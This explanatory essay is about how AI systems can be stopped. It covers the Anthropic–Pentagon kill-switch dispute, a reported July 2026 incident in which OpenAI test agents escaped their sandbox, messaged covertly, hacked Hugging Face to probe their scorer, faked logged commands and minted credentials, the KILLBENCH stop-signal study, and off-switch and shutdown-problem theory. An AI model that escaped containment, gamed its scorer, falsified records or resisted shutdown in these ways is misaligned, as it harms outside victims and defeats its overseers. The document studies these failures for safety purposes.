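On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse expected the full court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels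 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

### Removing Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to do the same, and in early March its chief information officer set a limit of 180 days.

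The lawyers Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein objected that the government could not call a supplier an acute threat and also say it was safe to use for another six months, Nolan reported. This is a good argument against the claim of urgency, which the Pentagon used to justify designating Anthropic without advance notice. It is less persuasive against a phase-out, because an organisation that depends on a product may sensibly decide that removing it overnight is more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

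Swapping Claude for another model would take minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which cited a source close to Palantir who called the swap simple. But staff also had to disconnect Claude from each tool built around it, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a network took "months and months and months".

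Scientific American expected retraining users to take much longer than changing the model. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts gave poor results and which answers needed checking. That knowledge would be less useful with a new model, which would make different mistakes. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine, while users were still learning where the replacement went wrong. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had built their own ways of working around Claude.

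As of 11 September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A BBC investigation found that the military was still using Claude after its August target, including for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran (republished in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). In October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using it.

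The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon missed its target. Lin's injunction does not obviously explain the delay, because it let the military change suppliers and left the other designation in force. Kahn pointed to Claude's place in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and said such tools were not "plug and play". The delay fits her view that removing Claude from the systems around it would be slow, but it doesn't show how long users took to adapt.

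### Who should hold the switch

A supplier's kill switch could restrain a government that misused a model. On a classified network, Anthropic could not enforce its limits or see whether the military was respecting them, and it would probably have learned of a violation only if someone told it. If only the customer can stop the system, outsiders have to rely on courts, Congress and the military's own officers to prevent misuse. Amodei thought the law on surveillance was already out of date, so he had little reason to be reassured by a promise of "lawful use".

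The same switch could get soldiers killed if Anthropic used it for a reason that seemed good to the company without knowing what was happening on the battlefield, or if an enemy stole the credentials and used it. Another objection is democratic, because voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

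Limits that both sides know in advance are less dangerous than a remote switch. If a model reliably refuses to choose targets, the military can discover this in testing and buy something else for that job. Anthropic did not contest that the Pentagon was free to do so. Hours after the talks collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, it too later added limits on surveillance after its staff and the public objected.

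American policy makes the military responsible for stopping autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon system's functions. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but neither the directive nor the principles require the supplier to have that ability.

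The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean approving each target. A contract for "all lawful uses" could therefore have allowed a use that Anthropic wanted to exclude. According to Kahn, Claude was not connected to weapons in March. It summarised information, and people decided what to do with it.

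If the military did build Claude into an autonomous weapon, the operator's off switch would partly address Anthropic's concern that the model would make mistakes, but only if the operator noticed a mistake in time. The switch wouldn't help against mass surveillance, because the system may be working as its operators want and the people under surveillance don't know there is anything to stop.

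## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: stopping agents outside their test environment

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike Anthropic, which had no way to reach the copies of Claude on the military's networks, OpenAI was running these agents on its own systems. Its staff could halt them, and nobody disputed their right to do so. But OpenAI did not realise that the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

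### 1,200 agents on a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on a sandbox to contain the agents, a computing environment with no open connection to the internet or the rest of the company. Agents using an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol.

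OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

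Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not get them into the system. They looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

These numbers are approximate because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they called unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of what its staff knew, and when, comes mainly from the company.

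### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI described these signs in a technical report published on 26 August. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

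On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic through an internal software service that it failed. Responders took the service offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The managers in charge of incident response still did not understand how important the messages between agents were. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

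The decision on 27 June is the hardest to explain by ignorance alone, because the responders had worked out what the agents were doing. They may have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI has since started to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test, which suggests that the responders, like Knight Capital's engineers, had little guidance.

### Hugging Face shuts out an unknown attacker

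The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. The company's security software, which uses a language model to pick out serious alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that autonomous agents had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model they used.

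Hugging Face couldn't switch off the agents because they were running on another company's computers. It could only shut them out, which it could do without knowing who owned the agents.

It is less clear how much of the attack Hugging Face's defenders cut short. The company later dated the last action it could recover to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, but METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on the 12th, for reasons it could not determine. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

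Other companies' safeguards hindered the investigation. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The hosted models' filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The security experts who objected to the withdrawal of Fable 5 had made a similar complaint.

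### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

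Nobody had yet connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack. The software developer Simon Willison called this his favourite detail of the affair in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

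Perez counts four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery, which came nine days after the first theft of data. He reviewed some 1,400 AI incidents and found that in those involving agents, the missing element was usually the technical capacity to stop them. OpenAI had that capacity and the authority to use it, but did not know that it needed to. Whether or not the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would cover an internal test like this one, a court or regulator would have been no better placed, because it could have done little with a power to order a stop until someone knew whom to order.

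OpenAI was also less able to stop the agents than its ownership of the computers implies. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using the research model and closely related models, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. It is now building tools to find and halt every run of a particular test or type of agent, which suggests that staff could not already do this quickly.

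### Stopping an agent layer by layer

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August, after several similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The concern stemmed partly from a government-backed assessment in July, which found that agents took actions affecting real people or organisations in 19 cases across 10 test runs. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

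The NCSC's advice is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on its agents immediately. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, and the organisation may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model, according to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Including credentials and actions already under way, an operator has five things to deal with:

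- **The process.** Ending the program around the model prevents new steps, unless another program restarts it or other copies are running.
- **Credentials.** Revoking a password or key closes an account to the agent and to anyone with whom it has shared the key.
- **Network access.** Blocking connections keeps the agent away from other systems even if it still has working keys.
- **The link to the model.** Without it, the program gets no further decisions from the model. If many agents use the same model service, closing the service halts them all.
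- **Actions already sent.** Emails, payments and scheduled jobs are now on other systems, and someone has to cancel them there.

OpenAI had to work through most of these. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six sets of programs the agents had started, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outgoing connections from the test environment.

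Credentials were a particular problem because agents could issue themselves new ones. On 19 July, agents using a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create new administrator credentials. Cancelling individual credentials does little good in such a case, so responders have to replace the key that makes them valid. Shutting down an agent also doesn't remove what it left behind, which other agents may find.

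The operator can prepare for much of this. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials it needs, for as short a time as practical. Staff can then cut off one agent without disrupting the others, and any key they overlook soon expires. OpenAI's agents had originally used a shared credential, so responders could not have revoked it for one agent alone. Network access should be off by default, except for connections the task requires.

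The order of the steps depends on the danger. If an agent is attacking another company, cutting the network first protects the victim while staff look for the agent's processes. If the agent has already scheduled jobs elsewhere, staff also need its logs to find those jobs, so they should save the logs before wiping anything.

### A payment agent halted after three of ten instructions

Suppose a company's agent has to make ten payments, and someone halts it after it has sent three instructions to the bank. If the other seven are still waiting inside the agent's process, ending the process stops them. If the agent has already queued them for a separate program to send, they will still go out unless someone revokes that program's credential or blocks its connection to the bank.

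None of these steps cancels the three payment instructions already at the bank. One payment may already have reached the supplier, in which case the company can only ask for its money back. Another may not be due until Friday, so the company still has time to cancel it. The halt therefore reliably prevents at most £7,000 of the £10,000 from leaving. Knight Capital faced the same limit with the trades it had already made.

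Restarting the agent is risky too. If it starts again from the top of the list, it will send 13 instructions in total and pay three suppliers twice. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique reference, so the bank or the company's software can reject duplicates. Someone should still compare the agent's list with the bank's records before switching it back on. Until then, the company doesn't know who has been paid, so it isn't in a safe state.

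### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new procedure, monitors check an agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and its actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that will end a test automatically if nobody answers.

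The rule puts the burden of proof on staff who want to keep a test running. On 27 June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false. They could not have done so, because the activity was real. But OpenAI only "expects" a pause, and its responders could still persuade themselves that one isn't needed. That makes the automatic shutdown worth having, though it is designed for when staff don't answer, rather than for when they answer and make the wrong decision.

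If staff used both half-hours in full, a stop could take about an hour. That is much quicker than the five and a half hours on 19 July, but longer than Knight Capital's whole accident. It could be too slow for agents like these. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's stolen credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting confidential data. An automatic block on network access could work within seconds and give responders time to investigate without ending the test.

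OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, after studying the incident closely. Monitors may also miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

Records can also mislead a monitor. METR found that agents had faked some of the commands shown in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had completed their tasks. The NCSC recommends storing logs where nobody can alter them, if possible. This helps only if the logs were accurate when written, so an operator should also keep independent records of network traffic.

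### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that the monitors review 1,000 harmless runs and wrongly flag 1% of them. At half an hour each, the 10 false alarms take five hours to review. A research laboratory can tolerate that work, along with up to 10 false stops if the responders can't clear the alarms in time.

The burden grows with the number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in July, and if the monitors reviewed 20,000 separately, the same rate would produce 200 false alarms and 100 hours of review. Even a good monitor would produce mostly false alarms, because real incidents are rare. If one run in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches it, the responders still get about ten false alarms for every real one. Knight's staff generally did not read their automatic error emails, and responders who are repeatedly woken by false alarms may also start clearing alerts without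 checking them properly.

Even so, a false stop does less harm here than in the other cases. Stopping an internal test strands no passengers and keeps no customers waiting. OpenAI loses some computing time and gets its results later, and it loses less if the agents' progress has been saved. A missed alarm could also harm outsiders such as Hugging Face, who never agreed to the test. Stopping too often is therefore reasonable for dangerous tests, but not for an agent that pays wages or schedules hospital appointments, where a false stop leaves someone without money or care.

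Agents are also easier to stop when staff are at work. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run autonomous experiments during office hours, when more people are around to watch, and move on to nights and weekends once their controls have proved effective.

Prevention would reduce the number of alarms. OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can reduce their tendency to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Testing the models' full abilities requires removing some of these protections, so being able to stop them quickly matters more in such a test than in an ordinary product.

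### Pausing the models themselves

On 25 July, OpenAI went beyond the agents in the test and stopped all training and inference involving the research model and models derived from it. It moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It has since decided case by case whether to let work restart, with network restrictions and extra monitoring.

Pausing training can keep a model from learning harmful behaviour, which halting an agent does not do. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents had an unauthorised message board and internet access, and the agents that set up a new board on 8 July used that model. They may have learned to do this in training. If so, ending their runs would have left the behaviour in the model's weights, and the next group of agents might have done the same thing.

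The incident also strengthened calls to slow AI development across the industry. Perez notes that days after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international means of deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Perez objects that these proposals address how fast companies develop AI, but not who should stop a system that is already running. Evaluators inside the companies might still have helped in this case if they had seen the 27 June alert and been free to question the decision to continue.

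### Can an outsider tell an agent to stop?

Hugging Face could defend its own systems but had no access to OpenAI's. The NCSC suggests making agents' activity easy for others to trace, for example by adding identifying information to the messages they send. With such a label, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI during the attack. But the agents routed some of their traffic through other companies' services, where the label could easily have been lost.

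Another possibility is to put a message where the agent will read it, telling it to stop. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure how well this works. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details, and placed a stop signal in the second web page each agent visited. They tried four kinds of signal, including a plain legal warning, on agents built from several models, one of which had been modified to remove its safety training.

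Some agents refuse a harmful request before they see any signal, so the researchers leave them out of their main measure. If 40 of 100 agents refuse on their own and 30 of the other 60 stop at the signal, the success rate is 50%, not 30%. The researchers count a success only if the agent stops as soon as it sees the signal, before doing anything harmful. They count agents that stop partway through separately.

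Lee and colleagues found that stopping an agent this way is not certain to work, and that the chance of success depends heavily on the model. The method would probably work less well outside the laboratory. The benchmark ensures that an agent sees the signal unless it has already refused the task, whereas a real agent might never open the page or might lose the part containing the signal. An agent may also have a reason to ignore a stop signal if stopping would prevent it from finishing its task.

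The researchers also gave the agents 250 harmless tasks on pages containing the signals, and all four signals stopped agents doing this harmless work. A website that used one would risk turning away a customer's shopping assistant while failing to stop some malicious agents. Closing the weakness and replacing the stolen credentials, as Hugging Face did, does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

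## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to let itself be stopped

A stop message on a web page works only if the agent that reads it complies. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of computer scientists and philosophers has studied which goals would lead a machine to comply and which would lead it to disable its own off switch. Most of their work is mathematics about idealised machines. Such a machine "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses it, whether or not it has feelings.

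### Why a goal can work against the off switch

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, the coffee doesn't arrive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A program that ranks plans by their chance of delivering coffee will therefore rank a plan that disables the switch above the same plan with the switch intact, even if nobody programmed it with an instinct for survival.

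Alexander Turner and colleagues made a more general argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates it with a machine that can switch off permanently or enter one of two rooms, each of which leads to further states. Suppose the machine could end up in any of ten states, including "off", and a goal picked at random is equally likely to favour any of them. Being off is then best for only one goal in ten.

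To resist being switched off, a machine needs a goal, information that people can switch it off, and some means of preventing them. Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem* that MuZero, a game-playing program made by Google's AI company DeepMind, appears to lack both the information and the means. Knight Capital's router lacked them too, so the only obstacle its engineers had to overcome was their own uncertainty.

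In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the argument is based on one goal at a time. A machine may also have the goal of respecting people's wishes, which could outweigh whatever it gains by staying on. The contrived tests in which AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism are weak evidence of what a model would do if shutting it down would prevent a disaster.

### The rules of the game

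Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, changed the machine's goal. Their machine tries to do what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It has a plan worth some amount U to the person, where U may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
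- It can describe the plan and wait. The person then either permits it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

The machine has only probabilities for U, the value of its plan. If it decides alone, it does best to act when the average of U, written E[U], is positive, and to switch itself off otherwise. On average, this policy yields max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and zero.

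Now suppose the person is a perfect judge, who permits the plan whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person removes every bad case and leaves every good one. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), and it is more if the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A machine with this goal has no reason to disable the switch, even when it is fairly confident in its plan.

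The result holds only if the person's decision carries information about U. If lightning switched machines off at random, it would stop good plans as often as bad ones, so a machine could never do better by waiting for it than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. The machine could therefore have good reason to protect itself from lightning while leaving the person's switch alone.

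### A worked example

For example, a machine might plan to reorganise a company's files and estimate a 60% chance that this will save the staff 40 hours of work and a 40% chance that they will lose 60 hours because they can't find anything. Acting at once would save 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0 hours on average. Waiting for a perfect judge, who stops the plan if it would waste time, would save 0.6 × 40 = 24 hours on average.

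Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person gets the decision wrong with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The good plan now goes ahead only with probability 1 − e, and the bad one slips through with probability e. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 60 × e = 24 − 48e.

This is positive as long as e is below one half, so the machine should consult anyone who is right more than half the time.

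If the machine becomes more confident and puts the chance of a good result at 90%, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 hours. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 60 × e = 36 − 42e.

Waiting is now better only if e is below one seventh, or about 14%.

| | Machine 60% confident | Machine 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 30 |
| Wait, person never errs | 24 | 36 |
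| Wait, person errs 10% of the time | 19.2 | 31.8 |
| Wait, person errs 20% of the time | 14.4 | 27.6 |
| Wait, person errs 50% of the time | 0 | 15 |

The less confident machine lets a person who errs 20% of the time stop it, but the more confident one bypasses that person. By the machine's own figures, this is the right choice, because the person would block so many good plans that asking would lose an average of 2.4 hours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a machine certain of its plan would bypass anyone who ever made a mistake.

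These figures are only the machine's estimates. If it estimates a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 60%, it will bypass that same person and save nothing on average, while waiting would have saved 14.4 hours. In this game, the machine has the least reason to wait when it is confident and wrong, which is when the off switch is most valuable.

For that reason Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), favours a separate shutdown module. It would be small enough for engineers to verify, and it would override the rest of the system even if they had made large errors elsewhere. But the machine must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, so the designers still have to solve a version of the original problem.

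### When the overseer is less able

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child a big red button, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving well. In the game, the machine applies the same reasoning to any adult it estimates to be a poor judge. If staff lose skill because they rely on the machine, their error rate, e, rises. If the machine also grows more confident as it gathers data, the error rate it will tolerate falls.

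The example may be too pessimistic about people because it uses the same error rate for every decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less often when more is at stake. A machine has more reason to consult such a person, because most of their mistakes are about trivial matters.

People can also look less competent than they are. Developers often train language models on forced choices between two answers. Someone who can't rank the two may pick one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such a person will appear irrational to a machine that assumes everyone can rank everything. The paper recommends letting people say that two options are not comparable. It also shows that when the person's judgment is imperfect, the machine stays under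 supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty, and a model that produces a single best guess does not.

Giving people better information is an unreliable remedy. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers a version in which the person and the machine each know things that the other doesn't. In that version, giving either of them more information can make the machine wait more often or less often.

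### The price of asking

Making a machine very unsure of itself might keep it deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the machine less useful. The machine does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a machine that is too uncertain asks humans so often that it becomes inefficient.

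Asking also takes people's time, which the basic game leaves out. In the example, if explaining the plan and getting an answer takes the equivalent of seven hours, the more confident machine should not wait even for a perfect judge, since 36 − 7 is less than 30. Waymo's cars had this problem in the San Francisco power cut, when their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the people meant to answer them.

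The game also sets the value of switching off at 0, so U measures how much better or worse the plan is than being off. If stopping does harm, the machine should tolerate less human error. Suppose that switching off the file-sorting machine interrupts other work and loses 30 hours. Wrongly blocking a good plan now loses 70 hours instead of 40, and rightly blocking a bad one saves 30 instead of 60. For the machine that is 60% confident, waiting is worth 12 − 54e, and the highest error rate it will accept falls from 50% to about 22%.

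A safe state therefore makes such a machine easier to stop and safer once stopped. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) says that Carey and Tom Everitt's stricter definition of a machine that accepts shutdown requires that shutting it down is never harmful. A chemical plant would not meet that definition unless stopping it included a safe shutdown sequence.

The game covers a single decision, and the person is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide whether to go ahead. The game also assumes that engineers can give a machine the goal of serving a person. Engineers train today's language models on examples and rewards rather than writing goals into them directly, and can't be sure what the models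 have learned.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) studied machines that are still learning by trial and error. A warehouse robot, for example, might try a short cut through a busy corridor where staff often stop it. If it scores each route by the results of taking it, the interruptions will lower the corridor's score. The robot may then learn to take a slower route or to avoid the people who carry the stop button.

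An "off-policy" learner can avoid this because it scores a move by the best result available afterwards, even if something else happened next. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Orseau and Armstrong showed that such a learner can find the best behaviour for its original goal as if nobody had interfered. This requires limits on how often people interrupt it. If staff stopped the robot every time it entered the corridor, it would never learn where the corridor led.

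The result concerns what the machine learns about its task, and doesn't guarantee that a machine able to foresee an interruption will allow it. Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback. If staff stopped the robot because it was about to hit someone, it would still rate the corridor as a good route the next day. In the off-switch game, a machine could learn from being stopped, because a press of the switch is evidence that its plan was bad.

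### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley asks what happens if the machine's goals are not the ones people intended. He takes up the shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. He defines it as the problem of designing a machine that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The machine must not try to cause a press because a machine that keeps getting itself switched off is of little use.

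Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult. They rest on conditions that look harmless, such as the machine thinking at least one step ahead and having consistent preferences:

- A machine that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press. One that prefers the outcome in which someone presses it will try to cause a press.
- A machine that can rank every pair of outcomes, and distinguishes between them well enough to be useful, will usually have one of these preferences.
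- A patient machine will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the greater the loss it will accept. But patience is also part of what makes a machine useful.

Thornley illustrates the claim about ranking with a machine that discovers facts. It can run for a short or a long time, finds between zero and five facts either way, and prefers more facts to fewer. There are therefore 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the machine is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with four. It would then have to prefer the long run if that run had five facts, and the short run if the long one had only three. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

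Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. Someone who urgently asks a machine to stop gives it evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, much as in the off-switch game. A machine that gives weight to people's wishes would also count ignoring the request as a bad outcome in itself. One of Thornley's conditions rules this out. Thorstad compares such a machine to his dog, which likes eating disgusting things on walks but drops them when asked. To show that a machine would resist a shutdown request meant to prevent a catastrophe, Thornley would also have to assume that it gives very little weight to people's wishes.

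Thornley had considered training machines to dislike interfering with the button, but he doubts that engineers could become confident that the dislike was strong and general enough, since they can't reliably explain or predict what trained systems do. Thorstad's objection weakens the theorems as a prediction that machines will resist shutdown, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to guarantee that a particular machine won't.

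### Making the machine neutral about when it stops

One of Thornley's conditions is that the machine can rank every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training machines to violate this condition. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible run of the machine from start to shutdown. The machine would prefer some runs to others of the same length, but it would choose at random between runs of different lengths, no matter how good or bad they were.

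Such preferences are incomplete, but people have similar ones. Thornley's example is someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always takes mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single score for each flavour can describe these choices. The machine's lack of preference would extend much further, since no improvement to a long run could make the machine prefer it to a short one.

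Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, a POST machine won't give up anything to change when it shuts down. It acts roughly as a person might if they were certain they couldn't affect when they would die. This should hold even if the machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so developers would not need to get its other goals right. He presents the idea as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make machines that either do what people want or reliably dislike resisting shutdown.

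The proposal assumes that developers can instil this pattern in powerful systems and that it will last. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Thorstad reports that in small grid games these agents learned to choose each length almost equally often and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Instilling the pattern in a powerful system that acts in the world would be much harder.

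A POST machine might also have a reason to change its own preferences. Because its preferences are incomplete, someone could offer it a series of trades that left it paying for something it could have had for free. It might fill in the gaps in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

Thorstad mainly objects that POST machines perform worse. Suppose a short run collects one coin and a long run collects ten. A POST machine chooses each half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary machine takes the long run and collects ten. The loss has no upper limit, because the POST machine would still choose the long run only half the time if it offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness, which compares a run only with others of the same length, differs from the everyday meaning.

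How much this matters depends on the job. A machine that answers questions rarely needs to prolong its own operation, but a delivery robot has to recharge. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a POST robot has no reason to spend time going to the charger unless its designers add a separate rule.

### Putting the stop command first

Benavoli and colleagues would keep the machine's other goals and rank the stop command above all of them. They give the command "lexical priority", after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. The machine's tasks would matter only in choosing between options that obey the command equally well. An ordinary penalty for disobedience can't create this ranking. If the machine loses 1,000 points for ignoring the command, a task worth 1,001 still makes disobedience worthwhile, and a larger penalty only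 raises the number of points the task must be worth.

The priority applies to whichever instruction the person has given. If she says "shut down", the machine must not evade shutdown, however valuable its task. If she says "stay on", it should stay on and has no reason to seek shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues show that this solves the shutdown problem in their model.

The solution assumes that the machine can learn this rule and can recognise a genuine command. The paper concedes that the rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences. An absolute priority also causes trouble when the machine is uncertain. If obeying a command outranks everything else, so does even slightly reducing the chance of missing one, and the machine might spend all its time checking for messages. Designers could tell it to ignore very small risks, but they would have to choose a cut-off, and the priority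 would no longer be absolute.

The command also needs authentication, which the emergency stop signal on Polish trains lacked. Its definition needs to allow for machines that can't safely halt immediately.

### A machine whose main goal is to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) reverses the original argument, developing an idea that Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, among others, proposed earlier. If machines protect whatever helps them reach their goals, developers could make shutdown the main goal and useful work the second. The machine would do the work only because it couldn't switch itself off.

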